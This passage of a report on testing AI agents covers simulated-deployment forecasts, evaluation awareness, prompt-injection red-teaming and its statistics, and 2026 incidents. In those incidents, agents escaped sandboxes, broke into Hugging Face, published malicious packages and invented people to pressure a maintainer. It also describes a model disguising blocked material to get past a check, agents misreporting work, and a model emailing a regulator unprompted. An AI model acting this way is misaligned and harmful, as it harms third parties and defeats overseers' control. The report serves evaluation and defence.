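5. An LLM judge with a fixed set of instructions labels each reply, and the share with a given misbehavior becomes the forecast of its rate after release.
6. After release, the same judge labels real conversations with the new model, and the evaluators compare the rates.

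The last step is rare in AI testing, and it is valuable because it can show that the evaluators' forecast was wrong. But it checks the forecast only against the judge's labels, which may themselves be wrong. If the judge misses half of all lies in both the simulated and the real conversations, the forecast can match the measured rate even though both are half the true rate.

Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, that took place between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 of them were with GPT-5.4. The judge looked for 20 kinds of misbehavior, including sexual content, invented facts and false claims about tools. The researchers mostly express errors as a factor:

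$$\text{error factor} = \max\left(\frac{r_{\text{forecast}}}{r_{\text{real}}},\ \frac{r_{\text{real}}}{r_{\text{forecast}}}\right)$$

If a misbehavior occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, forecasts of 5 and 20 both have an error factor of 2.

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's shorter account of the same work, reports that GPT-5.2 labeled replayed conversations as tests about as often as real ones (5.1 percent versus 5.4 percent). Explicit remarks about being in an alignment test and reasoning about oversight were also rare in the replayed conversations, at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

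### Forecasts and simpler baselines

OpenAI reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. The table shows six of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehavior | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
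| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools roughly three times as often as GPT-5.2. Its worst prediction was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had done a search. The real rate was 21 times the predicted rate.

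Evaluators could simply assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. The simulation beat this baseline in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). The published rates for GPT-5.4 give a median error factor of about 1.5 for both methods. Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale, over 60 forecasts for three models. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the old model's rates. A high correlation therefore mainly shows that the kinds of misbehavior that were common in the old model are also common in the new one.

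The researchers point out that the simulation forecast the new rate better than the old rate did in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But the old rate is by definition a poor forecast in these categories, so the comparison favors the simulation. Evaluators also can't know before release which categories will change this much.

The evidence on direction is more convincing, because the old rates can't predict whether a misbehavior will become more or less common. OpenAI also tests new models on "challenging prompts", real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. For disallowed content, the simulation predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes, while the challenging prompts predicted 7. In three of their six misses, the challenging prompts showed no change because neither the old model nor the new one produced any extremist content. An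 operator preparing to upgrade an agent could use such forecasts to decide which behaviors to watch most closely.

OpenAI's description of the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered needs some qualification. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts before the model's release in March, then improved the simulation and registered new ones in April. By then GPT-5.4 was in use, but nobody on the team had looked at the results they were trying to predict. The pre-release forecasts were not significantly better than either baseline. The final comparison with challenging prompts reached p = 0.047, but only after the team had seen the results and corrected two mistakes in its data, both of which had favored the simulation. The researchers therefore don't present this result as confirmation.

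To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations. A perfect simulation would produce the same misbehavior rates as real use, so any gap must come from the simulated environment. This gap explained most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst error factor would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers attribute the gap mostly to a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that serves users, which they have since fixed. Forecasts for later models will show whether the fix works.

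The simulation can also reveal new kinds of misbehavior. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an automated audit later found it in simulated conversations. The audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4. One success with a fairly common behavior is little evidence of how much the audit would miss.

### Rare failures and changing use

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of a million. OpenAI doesn't expect to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. The researchers reported no new misbehavior in GPT-5.4, but that finding covers only behaviors that occur in at least about one in 35,000 conversations, and it assumes that the audit always catches a behavior that appears ten times. An agent that deleted one customer database in every 100,000 jobs could pass such a check.

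Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for it. If evaluators include conversations about deleting data at 100 times the normal rate, each failure in them counts as one hundredth of a failure in the overall estimate. This works only for risks that evaluators can identify in advance and that appear in old conversations.

People may also use a new model differently. If it can run a browser and its predecessor could not, the old conversations contain no requests that depend on one. In the period covered, rates often varied more from week to week for a single model than from one model to the next, so the researchers suggest using the most recent conversations, though even these would miss requests for something that isn't yet possible.

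The method tests only one reply, although the user's reaction to it could change what happens next. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts. This is somewhat reassuring for chat but less so for agents, since false beliefs and lost rules can build up over many steps. The new model also continues a conversation that the old one began, as in the takeover tests of goal drift, so it may repeat patterns of behavior it would not have developed on its own.

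### Tools that change the world

Agents' work is harder to replay than conversations because one tool call can change what later calls return. If the new model refunds an order that the old one left alone, the next lookup has to show the refund. Evaluators usually can't restore every database and website to its earlier state, and an unreleased model with access to live systems could do serious damage.

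Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 make up the tools' responses instead. They used about 120,000 coding trajectories from OpenAI employees and gave the simulating model four aids:

- the record of the original run, so that an identical call could return an identical result
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands
- a searchable database of past tool calls and responses
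- read-only access to network services

A separate copy of GPT-5.4 then judged which of two endings to the same trajectory was real and which was simulated. It mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6 percent of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5 percent when the simulator had all four, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

This is a large improvement, but the researchers had tuned the simulator against this same judge over eight rounds, so a different model might still notice flaws. The record of the original run is also least useful when the new model takes a different path, which is when new misbehavior is most likely to appear. A simulated response can also be convincing but wrong. For example, a simulated refund tool might accept a card that the shop's real software would reject, and the transcript would look normal.

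When GPT-5.4 replayed its own trajectories, its misbehavior rates were close to the real ones. The forecast for GPT-5.5 was higher in most categories, but the researchers did not compare it with GPT-5.5's actual behavior after release.

### Public conversations and private ones

Outside evaluators can't see a company's recent conversations, so OpenAI tested a public substitute called WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with users who received free access to ChatGPT and agreed to publication. The researchers had three GPT-5 models write new final replies in 100,000 of these conversations. The average error factor was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave more, they were right 63.9 percent of the time.

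WildChat is much less useful for predicting how agents behave. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found error factors about 37 times as large in the six categories most relevant to agents, such as false claims of finished work, as in the others. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3 percent consisted of a single greeting.

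They also used WildChat to rank models from four companies. For the 11 models with published Petri scores, the two rankings were nearly identical (rank correlation 0.97). Perhaps ordinary conversations help predict how models behave when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll suggest, more cautiously, that Petri's overall scores largely reflect ordinary faults, such as invented facts and poorly judged refusals. They also worry that their judge, an OpenAI model, may favor other OpenAI models. The ranking barely changed when they used a different judge, but that judge was also an OpenAI model.

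Private data is better for forecasting, but it belongs to people who wrote it for another purpose. OpenAI used only conversations from users who let it improve its models with their data, and it automatically removed identifying details. A description of a rare illness or a family dispute may still identify someone after software deletes their name. A shop agent's records also contain the addresses and purchases of customers who may never have agreed to such a test.

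For privacy reasons, OpenAI's sample excludes temporary chats, business accounts, the company's coding agent, and traffic from developers who build their own products on its models. It also excludes conversations with attached files, for technical reasons. The forecasts for ChatGPT therefore cover little of the work that companies give to agents.

### Making simulated tests more convincing

Evaluators have to simulate at least part of any test situation that real records don't contain, such as an opportunity for sabotage. They can keep the simulated part short by replaying an agent's actual trajectory and adding the test request only at the end. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach, known as LURE, as coming close to the realism of genuine conversations.

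They tried two other approaches in their own work, published in September 2026. The first, critique refinement, improves what the auditor writes. An earlier version of Petri already had a realism filter, which scores each of the auditor's actions and requests a revision if the score is too low. In critique refinement, a copy of the target model explains what makes an action look like part of a test, the auditor revises the action, and the copy picks the more realistic of the two. In the main version of this method, four drafts go through the process twice, and the test continues with the best one.

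The other approach, DISH, runs the target inside the scaffold it would use in deployment, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. The target then gets the real system prompt and tool descriptions, but the auditor still makes up the tools' results.

To measure realism, the researchers showed the target pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and asked it which was more realistic. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which it chose the test, so 50 would mean it couldn't tell them apart. The two "Petri" columns differ because the researchers tried DISH only on coding tasks.

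| Target | Petri, all tasks | With critique refinement | Petri, coding tasks | With DISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 26 | 9 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 6 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14 | 23 | 1 | 3 |

Both methods helped, but every model could still usually identify the test. With DISH, only the gains for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant. Most of the coding tests involved high-stakes situations, which could have revealed that they were tests, so the researchers also re-created 50 ordinary Claude Code tasks. Even then, with either method alone, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 ranked the simulated version as more realistic in fewer than 20 percent of pairs. Souly and colleagues had found that older models performed near chance on similar work. Newer models may be better at spotting simulations, or the two simulations may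 differ in quality. Either way, evaluators shouldn't assume the older result still holds.

More realistic tests also revealed different failures. In the original tests, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic, unrequested steps, such as emailing a regulator after it found evidence of wrongdoing and received a blunt order to stop. The realistic versions applied less pressure and included a person it could contact, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns with that person instead. Sonnet 4.6 refused obviously harmful requests but often complied when the same kind of harm was part of routine work.

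Critique refinement takes more compute and can pull a test away from its purpose. For GPT-5.5, a judge's score of how closely the tests followed their instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73. When the researchers gave the ordinary auditor a similar amount of compute for more attempts, it found more worrying behavior, but in less realistic tests. More attempts are therefore better for finding the worst a model might do, but realism matters more if the model may be behaving well only because it recognizes the test. Using a copy of the target to improve the test also gives the model some influence over its own evaluation. The researchers saw no sign of collusion, but did not investigate it.

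### When a model doesn't mention the test

Evaluators often search a model's reasoning and replies for remarks about being tested. Souly and colleagues found such remarks in 36.3 percent of Sonnet 4.5's runs with reasoning and 17.1 percent of the pre-release Opus 4.5's. They found none in GPT-5's runs, but they couldn't read its reasoning, so that result can't be compared with the other two.

A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it. In an experiment by Ahlqvist and colleagues with Claude Opus 4.7, the average score for stated awareness fell from 19 percent to under 1 percent of the maximum after eleven rounds of critique refinement. But when asked to compare test transcripts with real ones, the model still picked out the test in 89 percent of pairs. The researchers regard stated awareness as a lower bound on actual awareness. They think the result of asking directly is probably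 closer to an upper bound, since a model that can identify a test when asked may not otherwise be thinking about it.

Training can make an agent's silence about being tested even harder to interpret. In one of OpenAI's tests, which gives a model a reason to falsify a log, o3's reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent of runs between late capability training and release, and its misbehavior fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for the right reasons or learned not to state its reasoning about the grader. Evaluators can get more direct evidence by running the same task with and without an obvious sign that it is a test. If the agent behaves differently, awareness of the test affects its behavior, even if the agent never mentions it.

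### Tasks from companies' own work

A realistic test environment is of limited use to a buyer if the tasks are unlike the work the company needs done. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 94 tasks based on the requirements of seven companies, in fields such as procurement, finance and clinical trials. Most benchmarks start from finished work with a clear specification, but these researchers spent about a month with each company to learn what it needed, because the written request often left out most of the job. One company asked only for Word documents to be converted to another file format, but the job also included identifying the phases of a clinical trial and extracting the rules that trigger each visit.

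The researchers and the companies then chose a part of the work that could stand alone and agreed on reference answers, sometimes drawn from real business decisions. They kept the vague wording and unstated requirements of the original request. Each set of tasks went through three or four rounds of trials and revisions, and several companies raised their standards as agents improved.

The best of 14 combinations of model and scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, scored 64.41 out of 100. The same model scored 53.45 in Codex, so a buyer who tests a model in one scaffold should not assume the result will carry over to another. Smaller gaps are less certain, such as the 2.56 points between Claude Code and Cursor with the same model. Lu and colleagues ran the best combination three times and give a 95 percent confidence interval of plus or minus 1.83 points, but this is the standard deviation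 of the three runs. A conventional interval would be about plus or minus 4.5 points, which is more than the gap between Claude Code and Cursor.

Opus 4.6 also judged many of the tasks, which could have biased the scores in its favor. But it led in procurement too, where a program checks the answers, so that bias can't explain its whole lead.

Hiring was the hardest field, with an average score of 30. In one task, the agent picks 6 of 24 applicants and is scored on how well its picks match the company's real decisions about whom to interview. If the company also chose six, random picks would score 25 on average. A low score on such a task doesn't necessarily mean poor judgment, because the company may have overlooked good applicants.

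AlphaEval gives agents realistic work but doesn't fully recreate the conditions they would work in. The agents work in isolated containers on fixed sets of files, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the software around a real business agent is hard to reproduce. They also don't test whether the agents recognize the tasks as a benchmark.

Still, tasks like these can expose failures that tidier benchmarks miss. Some of the procurement problems had no solution because their requirements conflicted. In most of their responses to these problems, the agents made up a "best effort" answer instead of reporting that no purchase could meet all the requirements. A company would miss this failure if it built its test only from jobs its staff had completed successfully.

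## Red-teaming agents

Even companies' realistic tasks mostly come from people who want the agent to succeed, but a deployed agent also reads text from people who want to misuse it. In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately look for ways to make a system do harm. They can find failures that a random sample of conversations might miss, because the sample only estimates how often failures happen without anyone trying to cause them. Suppose the refund agent pays the wrong account only when a message contains one peculiar sentence. Honest customers never write it, so a million ordinary conversations would not reveal the failure, but a thief who discovered the sentence could use it every day.

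### How prompt injection works

Red teams most often attack agents with prompt injection, which tries to make an agent act against its user or operator by putting instructions in material it reads. The attacker can type the instructions into the chat (direct injection) or hide them in something the agent will fetch, such as a web page, an email, a code comment or a tool result (indirect injection). This can work because the operator's policy, the user's request and a stranger's email all end up in the same context, and the model has to infer which to obey.

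*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) gives an example with an email assistant. A user asks it to check for urgent messages, and the email tool returns the inbox, which includes a marketing email from the attacker. That email contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The model writes the tool call, and the scaffold runs it like any other. The user gets a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline. The operator can't simply remove the tool used in the attack, because the assistant needs it for ordinary work.

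If the agent saves the attacker's text in its memory, the attack can outlast the conversation. A later session may retrieve the text as a stored fact, with no sign that it came from a stranger. A tester can check for this by planting the text in one session and looking for the unwanted action in the next.

### Designing a sound test

A red-teaming result is hard to interpret without knowing what the attacker could see and change. Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in which participants controlled a fixed part of one outside source. Participants could read the whole conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers rarely know this much, so the researchers call their success rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. That is reasonable in terms of access, but the rates average over participants of very different skill, and an expert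 could do better.

Attackers also need to be able to adapt. Testing with a fixed list of old attacks mainly shows whether the developer has dealt with those attacks. Dziemian and colleagues cite work in which adaptive attackers easily bypassed defenses with a reported attack success rate of zero. In their own competition, participants could read the agent's response, revise the attack and try again before submitting it for judging.

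The test also needs a benign control, which is the same task without the attack. An agent that refuses to open any email is safe from malicious email but can't complete tasks that require reading email. The invented figures below show why testers should score completed tasks and harmful actions separately.

| Agent | Completes task, no attack | Completes task, under attack | Takes harmful action, under attack |
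|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 88% | 6% |
| B | 40% | 39% | 1% |
| C | 90% | 45% | 1% |

Agent B causes less harm than Agent A partly because it does less of everything. Agent C works well until it reads something suspicious, and then it often stops. An attacker therefore can't easily steal from the shop but can disrupt its service.

The definition of harm also affects the result. In most of the competition's 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if a program found that the agent had taken the harmful action and an LLM judge found that its reply to the user concealed this. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts and was judged to have concealed it in about 53 percent of those, which gives the published success rate of 8.5 percent. For a company worried about deleted data, the 16 percent figure is more relevant, because the data is gone whether or not the agent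 admits to deleting it.

### Why the number of attempts matters

An attacker needs only one success, so the relevant measure is the attacker's pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, this equals $1 - (1-p)^k$. At a 1 percent success rate per attempt, an attacker has a 63 percent chance of succeeding within 100 attempts.

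Testers should measure attack success at several numbers of attempts instead of calculating it from a single attempt, because real attempts are not independent. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan found that strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 percent of the time on one attempt, 33.6 percent within ten and 63 percent within 100. If attempts were independent, the rates would be 38 percent within ten and 99 percent within 100. The measured rates are probably lower because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, so extra attempts on the hard ones achieve little.

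An average success rate also understates what an attacker can do after finding an attack that works. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, those on the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. The 44 selected attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on other models 44 to 81 percent of the time. One attack template, which presents the situation to the agent as a simulation, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Companies that use different models may therefore be vulnerable to the same attack, and an attacker can develop it on whichever model is easiest to access.

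### Two public competitions

The first large measurement came from a competition that Gray Swan held in March and April 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) among the sponsors. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules in 44 scenarios, such as getting a medical assistant to reveal another patient's records. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, including some against every model in every kind of scenario.

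Direct attacks succeeded in an average of 5.7 percent of user sessions and indirect ones in 27.1 percent. The success rate per attempt was lower, at about 3.4 percent (62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts). The organizers selected 4,700 strong attacks and replayed them against 19 models. With one attack per scenario, models broke their rules in 20 to 60 percent of scenarios. With ten, most models came close to 100 percent. Because the organizers chose attacks that had already worked, these results reflect what a well-prepared attacker could achieve rather than a typical one.

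Dziemian and colleagues' follow-up used only indirect attacks. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, with success rates ranging from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios included in the main results. These rates are not evidence of progress since 2025, because the second competition also required concealment in its scenarios and counted every attempt.

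Both studies found that more capable models were not reliably more robust. In the follow-up, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored nearly the same on graduate-level science questions, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. Developers' training methods seem to affect robustness more than general ability does.

Both competitions tested models in prepared scenarios rather than in finished products with all their usual protections. Gray Swan has since repeated the indirect competition several times, most recently in August 2026. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a new three-week public bounty targets production agent harnesses, the software in which customers use these agents.

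### Results from 2026

Developers now publish injection results in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests at release. The table's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 come from VentureBeat, a technology news site. The table also includes a comparison from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). "Safeguards" are protections outside the model, such as filters that scan for attacks.

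| Model | Test | Attempts | Safeguards | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 1 | Off | 7.03% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 1 | On | 2.09% |
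| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | Not given | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | Not given | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | Not given | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | Not given | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | Not given | 20.0% |

Only the rows with 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark support a comparison between models. They show an improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 and a wide gap between developers. Someone could easily choose a flattering number from the other rows, because the attacker's success rate against Opus 4.6 alone ranged from 0 to 78.6 percent, depending on the setting and the budget.

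Attacks through outside content remain much more successful than attacks through chat. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 percent of direct attacks written by OpenAI's automated red-teaming model, but on an average of 3.77 percent in OpenAI's indirect tests. The article's summary of these rates omits the number of attempts and the safeguards, so the rates can't be compared with those in the table. Still, a company that tests its agent only with hostile chat messages would miss the more serious weakness.

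### When tests reach real systems

A prompt injection test can use a fake inbox and a fake bank. Tests of an agent's hacking ability are harder to contain. Evaluators want to know what the model could do with the tools of a capable human attacker, so they often switch off the safeguards that would block hacking and sometimes allow internet access. In July 2026, three organizations discovered that agents in these tests had acted on real systems. No outside attacker had tried to mislead the agents in any of the three cases.

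OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that were supposed to be cut off from the internet and mostly from each other, but could still download software through an internal package service. They exploited flaws in the service to reach the internet, used the service as a message board, and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Of the evaluation's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198.

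*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI's account emphasizes the agents' attempts to look up solutions, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents could already produce the required answers, but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. The scorer didn't check this, so the break-in could not have improved their scores. If Wijk and colleagues are right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the agents' main reason for the attack.

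One exchange resembles a prompt injection. An agent paused because it reasoned that an action on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorized. Another agent then posted a go-ahead on the board, where any agent could write, and the first agent accepted this as permission and continued.

After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organizations in six of those runs. The prompt told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one scenario, the invented target company shared its name with a real website.

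The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was real in all four of its runs and did not stop. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation and published the package, which ran on fifteen real systems. An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic considers this pattern consistent with better behavior in newer models, but cautions that the comparison was not controlled. Each model faced a different scenario, which could explain the difference.

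Anthropic also describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That fits the early steps, when the models had false information about their surroundings. It fits the four Opus 4.7 runs less well, because the model kept attacking after its own reasoning had corrected the mistake. These runs also raise the reverse of the usual concern about evaluation awareness, because an agent that mistakes the real world for a test may do things it would otherwise refuse to do.

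AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and they took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer into approving the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm.

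Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21 percent). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in the same run, out of 35. These figures are poor estimates of how often either model would behave this way elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and some agents found and used accounts and instructions that earlier agents had left online.

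| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Agents broke through the isolation | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Safeguards | Reduced | Deployed safeguards off | Cyber classifiers off |
| Known extent | About 700 agents in the attack | 6 of 141,006 runs | 10 of 122 runs |

### Changes in testing practice

AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default, and is building finer network controls into its cyber tests. OpenAI is moving risky work into separate virtual machines with two independent layers of network isolation. Agents that need web content will have to use a controlled service that stores copies of pages. Anthropic plans closer checks of the outside companies that build its test environments.

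AISI is also adding checks that each task can be solved by the intended route, after a faulty prompt in some of its runs led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. It notes, however, that some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. OpenAI is training its models to report a broken task or stop safely, and is grading them on how they complete a task as well as whether they do.

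All three organizations are expanding monitoring during tests. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that responders traced a June 27 alert to an evaluation whose agents were using the package service as a message board, but that on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. Under the new rules, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

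These controls make the tests somewhat less realistic. Stored web pages can't respond to an agent as a live site would, and listing forbidden targets in the prompt hides what the agent would do without the list. Evaluators can partly address this by testing both the bare model, to see what an agent might do if its protections failed, and the full product, to see what customers would encounter. In a test that OpenAI built after the breach, its production scaffold and system prompt reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

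Evaluators can also simulate the people an agent might target. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes independent evaluations in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra created fake identities and tried to get malicious code into simulated software projects. The behavior closely resembles the most serious case at AISI, but involved no real maintainer.

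### What a clean result proves

OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox, the isolated environment for its agents, before the July evaluations, but the agents got out through flaws that nobody had known about. Like any clean red-team result, the earlier tests showed only that the testers had found no way out with the time and methods they had.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Anthropic's browser agent in 129 test scenarios. If these were a random sample of everything the agent will face, such attacks would probably work in fewer than 2.3 percent of scenarios. But attackers look for a web page or wording that the testers didn't try, and once they find one that works, they use it repeatedly.

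A clean result in one test may not hold in another. Opus 4.6 withstood 200 attack attempts in a coding environment, but VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker later succeeded against its successor, Opus 4.8, in 7.03 percent of single attempts at coding tasks. The rates alone don't show whether the newer model was weaker or the newer attacks were stronger. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorized target in a test where GPT-5.6 Sol did 48 percent of the time, but independent evaluators still got Astra to attack simulated maintainers.

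Developers can keep successful attacks and rerun them on each new version. OpenAI did this with known attacks on GPT-6 Astra's safeguards. It also added new rounds of automated red-teaming, because a model that resists every old attack can still be vulnerable to a new one.

For the refund agent, a useful report might state that five testers made 4,000 attempts over two weeks with all safeguards on, controlled only the customer's messages and the order notes, and triggered no unauthorized refund. If the shop later lets the agent read supplier emails, that result won't cover attacks through those emails, and the testers will have to try them separately.

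## Monitoring agents after release

Live monitoring, which means checking an agent's runs while people are using it, can detect unannounced changes soon after they happen. A shop can test for a change it makes itself, such as letting its refund agent read supplier emails. But it may get no notice when a payment company alters the data its software returns, a provider updates the model, or a sale brings in thousands of customers who write differently from those in the tests.

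Monitoring also covers many more runs than a test does, which helps in finding rare failures. If an agent refunds the wrong account in one of every 100,000 jobs, a shop with 10,000 jobs a week will have this happen about once every ten weeks, and monitoring gives the shop a chance to notice.

Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, regard unpredictable surroundings as the main threat to an agent's reliability in operation. Sometimes only the inputs change, as when refund requests start arriving in Spanish, and a well-built system can often cope. The danger is greater when the right answers change too, for example because of a new consumer law. The paper proposes software that flags unfamiliar inputs, plus a second layer that shows a human operator what the agent is doing, since an unfamiliar request may still get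 the right response. But a new law wouldn't necessarily make customers' messages look unfamiliar, so the first layer could miss the change. The proposal is conceptual, and it assumes that the agent's tools work and that nobody attacks the agent, so operators need other checks for tool failures and attacks.

### From a recorded run to a new test

Monitoring starts with the scaffold saving the full trajectory for each refund, which log analysis requires, along with the versions of the model, prompt and tools. Without the version numbers, the shop couldn't tell later whether a rise in mistakes began with an update.

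Ordinary code then checks the record against fixed rules, such as that a refund never exceeds the price. These checks take very little time. The monitor in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) took a median of 7 microseconds per run, compared with 3.6 seconds for the language model's own work. When one part of this monitor withheld an answer, the answer was wrong 85 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent of answers overall. But rules can be badly designed. Another part was right to withhold an answer only 24 percent of the time, which is worse than withholding answers at random. This was partly because it mistook list numbers and parts of dates for the figures it was looking for.

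An LLM judge then scores the rest, such as whether a customer who wrote "fine, whatever" had agreed to the refund. If the score passes a threshold, the system raises an alert. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) also recommends alerts for unusual sequences of tool calls and repeated failed steps, because the final output often doesn't reveal them.

How the system should respond to an alert depends on what the agent could do next. It can let a lookup go ahead while someone reads the alert, but it should hold a payment. Sometimes a person can correct the agent mid-task, which is faster and less risky than releasing a new version, according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*. An alert doesn't help if the people who receive it misjudge it, as OpenAI's staff did before the Hugging Face breach.

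Reviewers should also read a random sample of runs that raised no alert, because otherwise they won't learn what the monitor misses. Customer complaints can also reveal missed failures if the shop can link each complaint to its run.

The tester can turn a confirmed failure into a test by removing personal data and restarting the agent from just before the mistake, as in the tests that alter an agent's history. The tester also adds versions with different amounts and wording, to check that a fix works beyond the original case, and a similar but legitimate request, to check that the fix doesn't make the agent refuse too much. The shop can rerun these tests before every update.

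### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company went through most of this process with a model built to work on its own for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited, monitored internal use, it behaved in ways that earlier tests had not revealed.

In one case, OpenAI had told a model to share its results only on an internal channel, but the instructions for its benchmark task called for a public submission. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent an hour finding a way out of its isolated environment so it could submit the results publicly. Earlier models had given up at the same barrier, but that was weak evidence that a more persistent model would stop there.

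In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When an automatic check blocked it, the model disguised the blocked material so the check no longer recognized it, and openly described this as a way around the check.

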